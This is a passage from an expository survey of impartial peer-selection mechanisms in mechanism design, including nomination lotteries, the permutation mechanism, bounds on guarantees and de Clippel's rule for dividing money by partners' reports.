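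Credible subset admits a proposal if some set of reviews by its applicant would put it in the top k, and the ranking-based lottery admits an agent who ranks in the top pn whatever they report. If both use the same ratings and pn = k + m, the lottery admits every credible proposal, because an applicant who can reach the top k with one set of reviews cannot fall below place k + m with another. The lottery gives these proposals the same chance of a grant as credible subset does and may admit others, so on average it leaves no more grants unspent than credible subset.

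No impartial mechanism can avoid such losses entirely. Suppose every applicant rates proposal 1 just above zero and all others zero. A mechanism that selects proposal 1 with probability x gets a fraction x of the best possible score. If the applicant who wrote proposal 1 now gives high ratings to at least k others, those proposals deserve funding ahead of his, but an impartial mechanism must still select his with probability x. It then wastes one of its k places with probability x and achieves at most 1 − x/k of the best possible score. The two fractions are equal at x = k/(k + 1), so no impartial mechanism can guarantee more than that. With a harder argument, Kurokawa and colleagues show that k/(k + m) is essentially the best possible guarantee when k = m² and the number of applicants is large.

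Some mechanisms always award all k grants but restrict who competes with whom. *Strategyproof Peer Selection using Randomization, Partitioning, and Apportionment* (Aziz, Lev and colleagues, 2016) divides the applicants into clusters, and everyone reviews proposals outside their own cluster. Each reviewer hands out exactly one point in total, so nobody can change their own cluster's total. The clusters then receive grants in proportion to their points, with a lottery to round off fractions, and the highest-rated proposals in each cluster win. In the paper's simulations, this mechanism selected good applicants more often and more consistently than the other strategyproof mechanisms in the literature.

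### What the principal has to know

The principal no longer needs the full table of weights for the linear programme, but she still has to turn reports into peer values. That requires beliefs about who knows what, who marks generously and whose reports repeat the same gossip. If those beliefs are wrong, she may rank the wrong agents at the top.

The principal's errors do not give anybody a reason to lie, however. The proofs that the mechanism is DIC and never gives out more than one unit hold for any score that depends only on the other agents' reports. She could use the average of the marks each agent receives. The robust rank is then easy to compute, because Ada lowers her own rank the most by giving everybody else full marks. With more elaborate scores, the principal may have to try every report Ada could have sent.

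Agents can also be informationally small under average marks, even when everyone judges everyone. With 100 agents and marks from 0 to 10, one mark moves an average by at most about 0.1. If the averages are evenly spread over the scale, an agent can change its rank relative to about one other agent. If all the averages lie between 6 and 7, it can do so relative to about ten. A top group of ten places might then have no eligible members, and the principal would need 20 places to be sure of giving the good away half the time. The lottery works worst when the agents are hard to tell apart, though a wrong choice also does the least harm then.

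### Agents who know too much

Informational size is a maximum over all agents, so one well-informed person can make it large. Suppose there are 100 households, the top group has ten places, and the village head knows everyone's circumstances. Everyone else can move their own rank by at most five places, but the head can move hers by 99. Then δ is 0.99, and the bound 1 − δ/p is negative and therefore uninformative.

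The mechanism loses much less than the bound suggests. The head's robust rank is 100, so she never wins and in effect becomes a juror. At least four of the five highest-ranked households are still eligible, so the good is allocated with a probability of at least 40 per cent instead of 50, again provided the top peer values are not negative. The mechanism can fail when the well-informed agents are numerous and are also the best candidates. If all ten places belong to people who could each lift ten others above themselves, nobody is eligible and the principal always keeps the good. This could well happen in a small research field where the leading people review everything.

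The lottery offers some protection against favouritism, although the theory assumes that agents care only about their own chances. One agent's report can change a friend's chance by at most 1/(pn), or one percentage point when the top group has 100 places, whereas a lone juror can give the good to a friend.

### When one agent is far better than the rest

The lottery treats everyone in the top group alike, so it can easily pass over an outstanding candidate. Suppose one of 1,000 agents is worth 1 and the others 0.1. With p = 10%, the outstanding agent wins with probability 1%, and the expected benefit is at most 0.109. A single juror who can recognise the outstanding agent would choose that agent, unless they were the same person, and the expected benefit would be above 0.99.

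The principal could reduce the top group to one place. An outstanding agent would then win for certain if no report of her own could lift anyone above her. But in a year without such an agent, the leaders are close together, and the top-ranked agent could usually have lost first place by praising the second. In that case nobody would be eligible, and the good would go unallocated.

The principal has to fix the size of the top group before she reads the reports. If she chose a top group of one place whenever someone stood out, agents could gain by misreporting how close the field is. She can, however, toss a coin in advance to choose between a top group of one place and a top group of 100, and the mixture is still DIC. It gives an outstanding agent a chance of winning of just over one half, and it allocates the good at least 47.5 per cent of the time in a year when the leaders are close. Whether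 that beats a plain lottery depends on how often outstanding agents appear.

Some research funders already draw lots among highly rated proposals because they think reviewers cannot reliably rank the best ones. Regularity is a related assumption about value, that the candidates near the top are about equally worth funding. Funders who think this is false in their field should not expect the lottery to perform as described in Theorem 6.

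### Giving the leftover chance to a default recipient

A principal who cannot or does not want to keep the good can name a default recipient in advance, who receives it whenever the lottery selects no one. She must ignore this agent's report. Otherwise he could gain by making other agents ineligible, since their lost chances would go to him. The eligible agents' chances do not change, so the mechanism remains DIC.

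The default recipient of the leftover chance can be an outside body, such as a charity, whose information the principal does not need. Sharing that chance equally among all agents would not work, because each agent would then have a small reason to keep others out of the top group.

In the evenly spread example with 1,000 agents and p = 10%, the leftover chance is at most 5 per cent. A default recipient of average worth would raise the guaranteed benefit from 0.90 to about 0.93, if the principal loses nothing by ignoring his report. With 100 agents and the same threshold, the default recipient could get up to half the awards, so the choice of recipient matters much more. Niemeyer and Preusser discuss such default agents, and mandatory allocation requires some device of this kind.

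Bloch and colleagues use the same device for another purpose in their model of friends and enemies. The planner knows who is whose enemy and names one agent as the "sink", who receives any leftover probability. Only the sink's enemies may vote, and only their votes about their own enemies count. If a voter falsely declares that a needy enemy is not needy, that enemy's lost probability goes to the voter's other enemies or to the sink, who is also the voter's enemy. The total chance that one of the voter's enemies wins stays the same, so the voter gains nothing by lying. The mechanism always selects a needy agent when there is one, as long as any two agents other than the sink have a common enemy who is also an enemy of the sink.

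## Choosing one winner from the group's own nominations

The lottery in the last section works only if the principal can turn reports into peer values, which requires beliefs about what each agent knows. Many clubs and academies avoid that step by asking members to name the colleagues who deserve the prize. Each report is a list of names, and the principal wants a winner whom many people named. As before, an agent's ballot must not affect that agent's own chance of winning, a condition here called impartiality.

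Researchers in this field judge a rule by its worst case. Let Δ be the number of nominations that the most-nominated agent receives. A rule guarantees a fraction α if, for every possible set of nominations, the winner's expected number of nominations is at least αΔ. The expectation is taken only over the rule's own lottery, so the principal needs no beliefs. But she has to measure merit by the number of nominations, so a nomination from a good judge counts no more than one from a poor judge.

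### How one blank ballot defeats a rule without a lottery

Suppose Ada and Ben nominate each other and nobody else nominates anyone. A rule that uses no lottery picks at most one of them, say Ada. If Ben instead leaves his ballot blank, he still loses, because his own ballot cannot affect whether he wins. He is now the only agent with a nomination, so the prize goes to somebody without one or to nobody. The guaranteed fraction is therefore 0.

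The same example limits rules that choose the winner by lottery. When Ada and Ben nominate each other, their chances of winning add up to at most 1, so one of them, say Ben, has a chance of at most ½. Under an impartial rule, his chance stays the same if he leaves his ballot blank, which makes him the only nominated agent. No impartial rule can therefore guarantee that the winner's expected number of nominations is more than half of the maximum.

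### Two modest demands that conflict

Holzman and Moulin require every agent to nominate exactly one colleague. They consider two conditions, positive unanimity, which requires that an agent whom everyone else nominates must win, and negative unanimity, which requires that an agent whom nobody nominates must lose. The ordinary plurality rule meets both conditions but is not impartial.

Some impartial rules guarantee that an agent nominated by everyone else wins, and others guarantee that the winner has at least one nomination. In "majority with default", the principal names a default agent in advance and ignores his ballot. Any other agent who gets a majority of the remaining ballots wins. If nobody does, the default agent wins, even with no nominations. In "majority with default-maker", one agent's ballot names the default, so every winner has at least one nomination. But that agent can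 never win, even if everyone else nominates her.

Holzman and Moulin prove that no impartial rule meets both demands. Four agents are enough to show the idea. Suppose such a rule exists, and average it over all ways of renaming the agents. The result may be a lottery, but it still meets both demands and is still impartial, and it now treats all agents alike. This fixes its chances in the following four cases:

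| Ada nominates | Ben nominates | Cai nominates | Dev nominates | Ada's chance | Ben's chance | Cai's chance | Dev's chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cai | Dev | Ben | Ada | ¼ | ¼ | ¼ | ¼ |
| Ben | Ada | Ben | Ada | ½ | ½ | 0 | 0 |
| Cai | Ada | Ben | Ada | ½ | ¼ | ¼ | 0 |
| Cai | Ada | Ada | Ada | ¾ | 0 | ¼ | 0 |

In the top row the nominations form a ring, so all four agents are in the same position. In the next row nobody nominates Cai or Dev, and Ada and Ben are in symmetric positions.

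The next row differs from the top row only in Ben's ballot, so Ben's chance is still ¼. It differs from the mirror-image row only in Ada's ballot, so Ada's chance is still ½. Dev has no nominations, so Cai gets the remaining ¼. Only Cai's ballot changes in the bottom row, so he keeps his ¼. Ben and Dev have no nominations there, which leaves ¾ for Ada. But everybody else has nominated Ada, so she should win for certain.

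In a group of n agents, the same agent wins with probability (n − 1)/n, so lotteries do not avoid the conflict either. As Cembrano, Fischer and Klimm (2023) explain in *Improved Bounds for Single-Nomination Impartial Selection*, the conflict means that a rule without a lottery sometimes picks an agent with no nominations, or passes over one with n − 1 nominations for one with at most one. Its guarantee is therefore at most 1/(n − 1), or about 1 per cent in a group of 100.

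### Why the ballots cannot all go into one box

Plurality voting needs only the totals, so voters can drop unsigned ballots into a box. Niemeyer and Preusser's theorem on anonymity does not cover nominations, but Holzman and Moulin proved that if an impartial nomination rule uses no lottery and depends only on the totals, the same agent always wins.

Suppose Ben's total stays the same while one nomination moves from Cai to Dev. Only totals matter, so we can assume that Ben cast the ballot that moved, and his own ballot cannot affect whether he wins. (If somebody else already has n − 1 nominations, Ben may not have been free to cast it, but going through other totals leads to the same result.) By repeating such moves we can reach any division of the other nominations, so whether Ben wins depends only on his own total.

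Suppose everybody has exactly one nomination and Ada wins. Then she wins whenever she has exactly one. If Ben could ever win with some total, we could construct ballots that give him that total and Ada one nomination, and both would win. So only Ada can ever win.

### Districts

Holzman and Moulin's best practical proposal is a family of partition rules, which work for seven or more agents. Put Ada, Ben, Cai and Dev in one district and Eve, Fay and Gus in another, and make Dev the default agent. Everyone may nominate anyone, and the principal then proceeds as follows:

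1. She looks for a local winner in each district, meaning an agent with nominations from at least two members of that district. She ignores Dev's ballot in this step.
2. If there is one local winner, that agent gets the prize. If there are two, the ballots of all the other agents decide between them, and a fixed order of the districts breaks ties.
3. If there is no local winner, Dev gets the prize.

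Suppose Ada and Cai nominate Ben, while Dev, Fay and Gus nominate Eve. Ben and Eve nominate each other. Ben and Eve are the local winners, and Eve beats Ben by three ballots to two, not counting their nominations of each other.

Ben cannot change this, because Eve won her district without his help and his ballot does not count in the final. Cai could stop Ben from winning their district, but the prize would still go to Eve. Dev's ballot must be left out of the first step because he could otherwise withhold a decisive nomination and win the prize by default.

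Unlike with a jury, every agent can affect whether any other agent wins. However, Dev can win without any nominations if both districts are split. Holzman and Moulin expect this to be rare when there are many districts and people tend to nominate colleagues from their own field. Also, nobody can choose between two members of another district. A more elaborate version for 13 or more agents removes this limitation, but Holzman and Moulin consider that version too complex to use.

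### Drawing one ballot

The simplest impartial lottery draws one ballot at random and gives the prize to the person it names, so nobody wins without a nomination. If each of the n agents nominates one colleague, an agent's chance of winning is the number of nominations they receive divided by n, which their own ballot doesn't affect. All ballots can go into one box, because the theorem about totals applies only to rules without a lottery.

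Holzman and Moulin call this rule random dictatorship. With up to four agents, it is the only impartial rule that treats all agents alike and never picks an agent with no nominations, but with five agents other rules also qualify. Mackenzie later characterised the impartial lotteries that treat agents alike.

The random ballot does well in small groups and badly in large ones. Its worst case is one in which Δ ballots name the same agent and every other ballot names a different person. The winner's expected number of nominations is then

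(Δ² + n − Δ)/n.

With five agents and Δ = 2, the winner's expected number of nominations is 1.4, or 70 per cent of the maximum, the lowest share for any case with five agents. With 100 agents and Δ = 10, it is 1.9, or 19 per cent, because the leader wins only one time in ten and no one else has more than one nomination.

### Letting a runner-up win too

Tamura and Ohseto showed in 2014 that a rule can meet both unanimity demands if it allows several winners. In their rule, plurality with runners-up, the agents with the most nominations all win. If a single leader is ahead by exactly one nomination, any runner-up who nominated the leader also wins.

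Tamura (2015), in *Characterizing minimal impartial rules for awarding prizes*, gives an equivalent test that makes the rule's impartiality obvious. An agent wins if nobody has more nominations when the agent's own ballot is left out.

Suppose Ada, Cai and Dev nominate Ben, while Ben and Eve nominate Cai. Ben leads by three to two. Cai also wins, because without his own ballot they are tied at two each. If Cai had nominated Ada to lower Ben's count, he and Ben would have tied and both would still have won, so he gains nothing by doing this.

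Tamura (2016), in *Essays in Mechanism Design*, explains that plurality with runners-up meets both unanimity demands when there are four or more agents. An impartial rule that depends only on nomination totals cannot meet positive unanimity, however many winners it allows. Tamura also proves that plurality with runners-up is the strictest impartial rule that meets three conditions: it treats agents alike as candidates, it lets two voters swap ballots without affecting anyone else, and it never takes a prize away from a winner who receives extra nominations. Any other impartial rule that meets these conditions gives prizes to at least the same people.

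This helps a foundation that can award a second medal, but one with a single post to fill benefits only if it is willing to use a lottery.

### Two groups

Alon, Fischer, Procaccia and Tennenholtz (2011) started the search for lotteries with good guarantees. They allow agents to nominate any number of colleagues, or none. Take five agents with these ballots:

| Agent | Nominates | Nominations received |
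|---|---|---|
| Ada | Ben, Cai | 0 |
| Ben | Cai | 2 |
| Cai | Ben | 3 |
| Dev | Cai | 1 |
| Eve | Dev | 0 |

In the two-group mechanism, the principal tosses a coin for each agent to decide whether the agent is a judge or a candidate. The candidate with the most nominations from judges wins, and the principal breaks ties at random. If Ada and Dev are the judges, and both nominate Cai, one nominates Ben and neither nominates Eve, then Cai wins. If Cai were a judge instead, he could not win.

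Over all 32 ways the coins can fall, Cai wins about 40 per cent of the time. The winner has 1.91 nominations on average, compared with Cai's three.

The mechanism guarantees that the winner's expected number of nominations is at least a quarter of the maximum, Δ. The most-nominated agent is a candidate with probability ½. When he is, half of his nominators are judges on average, so he has an expected Δ/2 nominations from judges. The winner has at least as many, so the winner's overall expectation is at least ½ × Δ/2 = Δ/4. The worst case is a single nomination in a large group. If only Ada nominates anyone, and she nominates Ben, her nomination counts only if she is a judge and he is a candidate, which has probability ¼.

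### One agent at a time

Fischer and Klimm improve on this in *Optimal Impartial Selection* with what they call the permutation mechanism. The principal puts the agents in a random order and goes through them one by one. At any point one agent is the leader, and the principal keeps a record of how many nominations the leader had from the agents before him. For each newcomer she does the following:

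1. She counts the newcomer's nominations from the agents already considered, but leaves out the current leader's ballot.
2. If this count at least equals the record, the newcomer becomes the leader. Otherwise the old leader stays.
3. If the leader has changed, she sets the record to the new leader's nominations from everyone already considered, now including the old leader.

The agent who leads at the end wins. With the ballots above and the order Ada, Ben, Dev, Cai, Eve, this happens:

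| Newcomer | Count without the leader's ballot | Record to match | Leader afterwards | Record afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | – | – | Ada | 0 |
| Ben | 0 | 0 | Ben | 1 |
| Dev | 0 | 1 | Ben | 1 |
| Cai | 2 | 1 | Cai | 3 |
| Eve | 0 | 3 | Cai | 3 |

Ben's record is 1 because Ada's ballot counts once she has lost the lead. When Cai arrives, Ada's and Dev's nominations are enough for Cai to replace Ben, and Ben's nomination then raises Cai's record to 3.

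The mechanism is impartial because the principal uses a ballot only when its author can no longer win. Among the agents already considered, only the current leader can still win, so the principal does not use his ballot while he leads. Otherwise he could keep the lead by not nominating the next agent.

Ties have to go to the newcomer so that the final record is always the highest number of nominations that any agent has from the agents before it. Suppose the record is 2 and the newcomer has nominations from the leader and two others. The leader's nomination doesn't count in the comparison, so this is a tie. If ties went to the leader, he would stay, although the newcomer has three nominations from earlier agents.

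Each nominator of the most-nominated agent comes before him with probability ½, so he has Δ/2 nominations from earlier agents on average. The final record is at least as high as his count from earlier agents, and the winner has at least as many nominations as the record. The mechanism therefore guarantees half the maximum on average, and the example of Ada and Ben showed that no impartial rule can guarantee more. Alon and his co-authors had conjectured that such a mechanism existed, according to *Optimal Impartial Selection*.

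The mechanism guarantees that the winner has, on average, at least half the maximum number of nominations, and it typically does better. In the five-agent example, Cai wins in 67 of the 120 possible orders, Ben in 39 and Dev in 14. The winner has 2.44 nominations on average, or 81 per cent of the maximum.

One drawback is that the principal has to read the ballots one at a time, so she sees who nominated whom. Fischer and Klimm also describe a version that uses k groups instead of single agents, so she can count each group's ballots together. It guarantees (k − 1)/2k, or 37.5 per cent with four groups and 45 per cent with ten.

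### Why juries do badly here

The two-group mechanism is a lottery over juries, and Niemeyer and Preusser show that juries are nearly optimal in large groups of interchangeable agents. Yet the permutation mechanism's guarantee is twice that of the two-group mechanism.

The two-group mechanism is about as good as juries can get in this setting, because a single nomination may be the only evidence. Suppose one agent out of 100 nominates another, and nobody else nominates anyone. A jury can act on the nomination only if the nominator is a juror and the nominee is a candidate. With 50 jurors, this is true of 50 × 50 of the 9,900 possible pairs, or about a quarter, and any other size of jury does worse. Otherwise, the jury can choose the nominee only by luck, about one time in a hundred. Choosing the jury at random averages over such cases, so it cannot guarantee the nominee much more than a one-in-four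 chance of winning either.

The permutation mechanism succeeds whenever the nominator comes before the nominee, which happens half the time. Most agents in the order are first candidates and then judges of those who come after them.

A jury can still do worse than a fixed order when mechanisms are judged by expected value instead of the worst case. If the principal thinks every pair is equally likely to be the nominator and the nominee, one fixed order still achieves ½, while the best jury achieves only about ¼. Niemeyer and Preusser's result relies on newcomers who can take over as jurors, but here nobody can replace the only person who knows about the only good candidate.

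Random juries work better when nominations are plentiful. If Cai has 400 nominations in a group of 1,000, a random jury of 100 leaves him eligible to win nine times out of ten and includes about 40 of his nominators. Bousquet and colleagues give a mechanism that guarantees the winner an expected share of Δ, the largest number of nominations anyone receives, that approaches 1 as Δ grows.

### Exactly one nomination each

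If everyone has to nominate exactly one colleague, there can't be only one nomination in total. When Δ is 1, everyone receives exactly one nomination, so any winner is equally good.

The hard cases begin at Δ = 2. Suppose one agent in a large group has two nominations and almost everyone else has one. The permutation mechanism is sure to pick him only if he comes after both his nominators in the random order, which happens a third of the time. Otherwise the winner usually has one nomination. The winner's average number of nominations is about ⅓ × 2 + ⅔ × 1 = 4/3, or two thirds of the maximum.

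Cembrano and colleagues prove that the permutation mechanism never does worse than this, and that another rule does slightly better. With up to five agents, this second rule draws a random ballot. In larger groups it uses the permutation mechanism about 79 per cent of the time and a variant of plurality with runners-up the rest of the time.

The variant breaks ties in a fixed order, so at most two agents can pass Tamura's test: the leader and one other agent who would lead if his own ballot did not count. Each usually gets the prize with probability ½. A third agent cannot pass because any agent who passes without being the leader must have nominated the leader, and two such agents cannot each be ahead of the other.

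The mixture guarantees 2105/3147 of the maximum, or about 0.669, which is only 0.002 more than the permutation mechanism. Cembrano and colleagues also prove, using a group of seven, that no impartial rule can guarantee more than 76/105, or about 0.724. For large groups their bound rises towards ¾, and nobody knows whether a rule can get close to it.

### Several winners

With two prizes, a lottery is unnecessary if the principal may sometimes award only one. Bjelde, Fischer and Klimm fix an order of the agents and run the permutation mechanism through it once forwards and once backwards. Every nominator of the most-nominated agent comes before him in one of the two runs, so his nominations from earlier agents add up to Δ across the runs. The winners together therefore have at least Δ nominations. The best pair has at most 2Δ, so the rule guarantees at least half of that pair's total.

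Alon and his co-authors showed, however, that if the principal has to award exactly k prizes, no rule without a lottery guarantees any fixed fraction.

Cembrano, Fischer and Klimm (2025), in *Impartial Selection with Predictions*, survey the best bounds. For one, two and three winners they are:

| Winners | Ballots | Lottery | Best guarantee known | Proven limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | any number of nominations | no | 0 | 0 |
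| 1 | any number of nominations | yes | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 1 | exactly one nomination | yes | 0.669 | 0.724 |
| up to 2 | any number of nominations | no | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| up to 2 | any number of nominations | yes | 2/3 | 3/4 |
| up to 3 | any number of nominations | no | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| up to 3 | any number of nominations | yes | 0.602 | 4/5 |

These bounds date from October 2025, and no 2026 paper seems to have closed any of the remaining gaps. The gaps matter mainly when there are few prizes, because Alon and his co-authors designed a lottery for k winners whose guarantee approaches 1 as k grows.

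### Counting the shortfall

One nomination against two gives the same ratio as 50 against 100. The principal may care more about the shortfall, meaning the most-nominated agent's total minus the winner's.

By this measure, some rules without a lottery do reasonably well. *Impartial Selection with Additive Approximation Guarantees* (2019) notes that Holzman and Moulin's majority with default never falls short by more than about half the group, since anyone with a clear majority wins. When each agent may cast only a few nominations, the rule in *Impartial Selection with Additive Guarantees via Iterated Deletion* (Cembrano, Fischer and colleagues, 2022) does much better. Its shortfall grows no faster than the square root of the group's size, so the bound is only ten times as high for a group 100 times as large. If the leader has a fixed share of all the nominations, the shortfall becomes negligible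 as the group grows.

If agents may nominate as many colleagues as they like, every impartial rule without a lottery has a worst-case shortfall of n − 1, as bad as never awarding the prize. For each such rule, there are ballots in which one agent is nominated by everyone else, but the rule picks nobody or someone with no nominations. A randomised mechanism can keep the expected shortfall to the order of n^(2/3), apart from a small logarithmic factor.

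### Weighted nominations and constraints on the winners

Nominations can also carry weights, as when Ada gives Ben 9 points and Cai 6. The principal may face limits on which people can win together, such as a fixed budget for grants of different sizes or a rule that she can fund at most one person per department.

If removing someone from a permitted set of winners always leaves another permitted set, the two-group mechanism still guarantees, on average, a quarter of the points of the highest-scoring permitted set. For each nomination of a member of that set, the nominator is a judge and the nominee is a candidate with probability ¼. The judges therefore give the candidates in the set a quarter of its points on average. These candidates form a permitted set themselves, and the principal picks the permitted set of candidates with the most points from the judges, so the winners receive at least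 as many points.

*Impartial Selection Under Combinatorial Constraints* gives better guarantees when each agent nominates one colleague: one third for budget constraints and one half for a class of constraints that includes a limit of one winner per department.

### Using a prediction

Sometimes the principal has a guess about who will get the most nominations, perhaps from an outside expert or a language model. She could give that agent the prize, but if the guess is wrong, the winner might have no nominations.

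The 2025 paper by Cembrano and colleagues adapts the permutation mechanism to use a guess about who has the most nominations. The predicted agent gets a number ρ, which the principal chooses between ½ and 1, and every other agent gets a random number between 0 and 1. The principal then goes through the agents from the lowest number to the highest. If the prediction is right, each of the predicted agent's nominators comes before him with probability ρ, so the rule guarantees a fraction ρ of the maximum. If it is wrong, the worst case is that only the predicted agent nominated the best one. He comes before the best agent with probability 1 − ρ, so the rule guarantees a fraction 1 − ρ.

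With ρ = 0.8, the principal is guaranteed 80 per cent if the guess is right and 20 per cent if it is wrong. Under any impartial rule, these two guarantees add up to at most 100 per cent.

She could get the same two guarantees by giving the prize to the predicted agent with probability 2ρ − 1 and running the ordinary permutation mechanism otherwise. But if ρ = 0.8, the prediction is Cai and everybody else nominates Ben, Cai would still win at least 60 per cent of the time, whereas the adapted mechanism picks Ben unless he is among the first two in the order.

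Using a prediction weakens the worst-case guarantee less in other settings. If everyone nominates exactly one colleague, the principal can put the predicted agent last. She gets the full maximum if the prediction is right and at least half of it if the prediction is wrong, compared with about two thirds without a prediction. With two prizes and no lottery, she can put the two predicted agents at opposite ends of the order. She gets the full maximum if the prediction is right. If it is wrong, she still gets half, the most that any such rule can guarantee without a prediction. With ten prizes and ρ = ½, she is guaranteed 95 per cent if the prediction is right and 59 per cent if it is wrong.

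The guess has to be independent of the ballots. If the principal based it on a preliminary count, agents could use their nominations to influence who got the favourable place in the order.

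## Dividing a sum of money by the partners' views of one another

Unlike a single prize, a sum of money can be split. If we read each person's chance of winning as a share of the money, as Niemeyer and Preusser suggest, every DIC lottery over one prize is also a rule for dividing money.

Economists studied division before prizes. Holzman and Moulin trace the idea of impartial decisions to de Clippel, Moulin and Tideman (2008), in *Impartial division of a dollar*, who ask how partners should divide a profit when only the partners know who did what. They impose three requirements:

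- Each partner reports only how the others' contributions compare, for example that Ben did twice as much as Cai.
- A partner's report never affects that partner's own share.
- If one division of the money agrees with all the reports, the partners get that division.

They call the last requirement consensus. They also want the rule to be exact, meaning that it always divides the whole sum, so it can split a bill as well as a profit.

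### Why three partners cannot do it

Suppose Ben contributed x times as much as Ada, and Cai y times as much. Ben's report compares Ada with Cai, so it contains y, and Cai's report contains x. If all three reports agree, Ada's share must be

1/(1 + x + y).

De Clippel and colleagues prove that this leaves only one possible rule. Whatever Ben and Cai report, Ada can make all three reports agree by saying that Ben did x/y times as much as Cai. Consensus then gives her 1/(1 + x + y). Since her report cannot affect her share, she must get that amount whatever she reports. The same reasoning fixes Ben's and Cai's shares.

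The resulting rule wastes money whenever the reports conflict. Suppose Ada says that Ben did twice as much as Cai, Ben says that Cai did twice as much as Ada, and Cai says that Ada did twice as much as Ben. Each partner gets 1/(1 + 2 + ½) = 2/7 of the money, so a seventh is left over. If each says "ten times" instead of "twice", the partners together get 27 per cent of the money.

Goldman and Procaccia (2014) note in *Spliddit* that scaling the shares up to use the whole sum would let partners gain by lying again. In the "twice" example, each partner would get a third after scaling. If Ada instead claimed that Ben did vastly more than Cai, Cai's unscaled share would fall almost to zero and Ben's would rise only to a third. Ada's unscaled share would stay at 2/7, but scaling would raise it to about 46 per cent.

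The impossibility follows from the theorem on three agents and mandatory allocation by a short calculation that none of these papers contains. By that theorem, an exact impartial rule is a mixture of fixed winners and panels of one, so Ada's share is a function of Ben's report plus a function of Cai's. *Three-agent Peer Evaluation* (Knoblauch 2008) derives this form directly. Ada gets whatever Ben and Cai do not. If we hold her report fixed, Ben's share depends only on Cai's report, and Cai's only on Ben's.

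For any such sum, the effect of changing x from 1 to 2 must be the same whether y is 1 or 2. Consensus would require these shares for Ada:

| | y = 1 | y = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| x = 1 | 1/3 | 1/4 |
| x = 2 | 1/4 | 1/5 |

Raising x lowers her share by 1/3 − 1/4 = 1/12 in the left column and by 1/4 − 1/5 = 1/20 in the right. These decreases differ by 1/30, so no exact impartial rule satisfies consensus.

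Knoblauch shows that under every exact impartial rule, some set of consistent reports leaves a partner at least a third of the whole sum short of the consensus share. This follows from the theorem on three agents. Under each fixed winner or panel of one, at most two partners can receive anything, so the three partners' largest possible shares add up to at most 2. At least one partner can therefore never get more than 2/3, even if the others agree that this partner did all the work.

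Knoblauch also gives a rule that never misses by more than a third. It simplifies to a familiar procedure in which each partner divides a third of the money between the other two in the proportions that partner reports. If the contributions are 1, 2 and 4 and everyone reports them truthfully, the partners get 18, 33 and 49 per cent instead of their proportional shares of 14, 29 and 57. In *Dividing profits three ways*, Boudreau and Knoblauch (2011) look for the rule that minimises the average departure instead of the largest. They solve a simple version exactly and others only approximately.

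### The method for four or more

With four partners, Ada can no longer always make the reports agree by changing only her own, so consensus restricts her share less. De Clippel and colleagues use this freedom to build exact rules. They divide the money into n equal parts and make each partner the "residual claimant" of one part. They share out each part among the other partners without using the residual claimant's report, and the residual claimant gets what is left.

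Let Mₕ(j/i) be the average of the reported ratios of j's contribution to i's, taken over all partners except i, j and h. When h is the residual claimant, any other partner i gets this fraction of the part:

sᵢ(h) = 1 / (1 + Σ Mₕ(j/i)), summing over all j other than i.

The residual claimant gets sₕ(h) = 1 − Σ sᵢ(h), summing over all i other than h. Partner i's share of the whole sum is the average over the n parts:

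fᵢ = (1/n) Σₕ sᵢ(h).

No partner's report affects their own share. Partner i's claims on the parts where someone else is the residual claimant depend only on other people's reports, and i's residual depends on a division that ignores i's report. The method needs at least four partners because each pair must be compared by someone who is neither in the pair nor the residual claimant. With three partners, if Ada is the residual claimant, her report is ignored and nobody is left to compare Ben with Cai.

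The residual is never negative, because disagreement shrinks the other claims. If one partner says that Ben did twice as much as Cai and another says he did half as much, the average ratio of Ben's contribution to Cai's is 1.25, and so is the average ratio of Cai's to Ben's, which lowers both men's claims. De Clippel and colleagues allow other kinds of average, such as the geometric mean, as long as the average of the ratios times the average of their reciprocals is never below 1. The harmonic mean fails this test.

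Ada, Ben, Cai and Dev share a profit of £1,000, to which they contributed in the ratio 4 : 3 : 2 : 1. If all their reports match these contributions, every part is divided in the same proportions, and the partners get £400, £300, £200 and £100.

Now let Dev report that the other three contributed equally, while everybody else reports as before. The four parts of £250 go as follows:

| Residual claimant | Ada | Ben | Cai | Dev |
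|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | £91.07 | £71.43 | £62.50 | £25.00 |
| Ben | £80.00 | £78.33 | £66.67 | £25.00 |
| Cai | £83.33 | £78.95 | £62.72 | £25.00 |
| Dev | £100.00 | £75.00 | £50.00 | £25.00 |
| Total | £354.40 | £303.71 | £241.89 | £100.00 |

Ada's £80 in the second row comes from three ratios, each comparing another partner's contribution with hers. Cai and Dev put Ben's contribution at 0.75 and 1 times hers, which averages 0.875. The other two ratios each come from the only partner who can make the comparison: Dev puts Cai's contribution at 1 times hers, and Cai puts Dev's at 0.25. Her fraction is 1/(1 + 0.875 + 1 + 0.25) = 0.32, and 0.32 × £250 is £80. Dev's report moves about £46 away from Ada, mostly to Cai, and leaves his own share at exactly £100.

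De Clippel and colleagues say that the method still works when some partners cannot judge everybody, as long as at least two others can compare each pair of partners.

### How much consensus demands

Consensus applies only when the reports agree on every pair, which de Clippel and colleagues call a "knife-edge case". Real partners will rarely do so. But if the reports nearly agree on a division, the method also gives an outcome close to that division, which consensus alone does not guarantee.

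A stronger requirement would be to respect agreement about a single pair even when the partners disagree about others, but no rule can do this. Suppose every partner who can judge the pair in question says that Ada did twice as much as Ben, Ben twice as much as Cai, Cai twice as much as Dev, and Dev twice as much as Ada. Nobody judges themselves, so each partner reports only two of these ratios and each report is coherent, but no division satisfies all four.

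The gain from consensus is largest when contributions are very unequal. An earlier version of *Impartial division of a dollar* (de Clippel, Moulin and colleagues, 2006) mentions a simpler rule for comparison, in which each partner divides an equal part of the money among the others. This rule is impartial and exact, and for three partners it is the same as Knoblauch's rule. With honest reports of 4 : 3 : 2 : 1, the four partners would get £379, £302, £210 and £109, close to £400, £300, £200 and £100. But if Ada did all the work, she would get only £750 of the £1,000.

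### Spite and collusion

The simpler rule limits the damage that one hostile partner can do. Suppose Ben reports that Ada contributed nothing and is honest about the others. Ada's share falls from £379 to £236 under the simpler rule and from £400 to £181 under the consensual method. The second fall is larger because in two of the four parts only Ben can compare her with one of the others, and his report reduces her claim there to zero. Ben's own share doesn't change under either rule, so he has no selfish reason to do this, but he might do it out of anger.

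The 2006 version recommends a median as protection against such reports. A median ignores one extreme opinion only if there are at least three opinions, and the method sometimes has only n − 3 opinions on a pair, so the protection is complete only with six or more partners. Even under the arithmetic mean, Ada loses everything only if all the others say that she deserves nothing and agree on how to divide the money among themselves.

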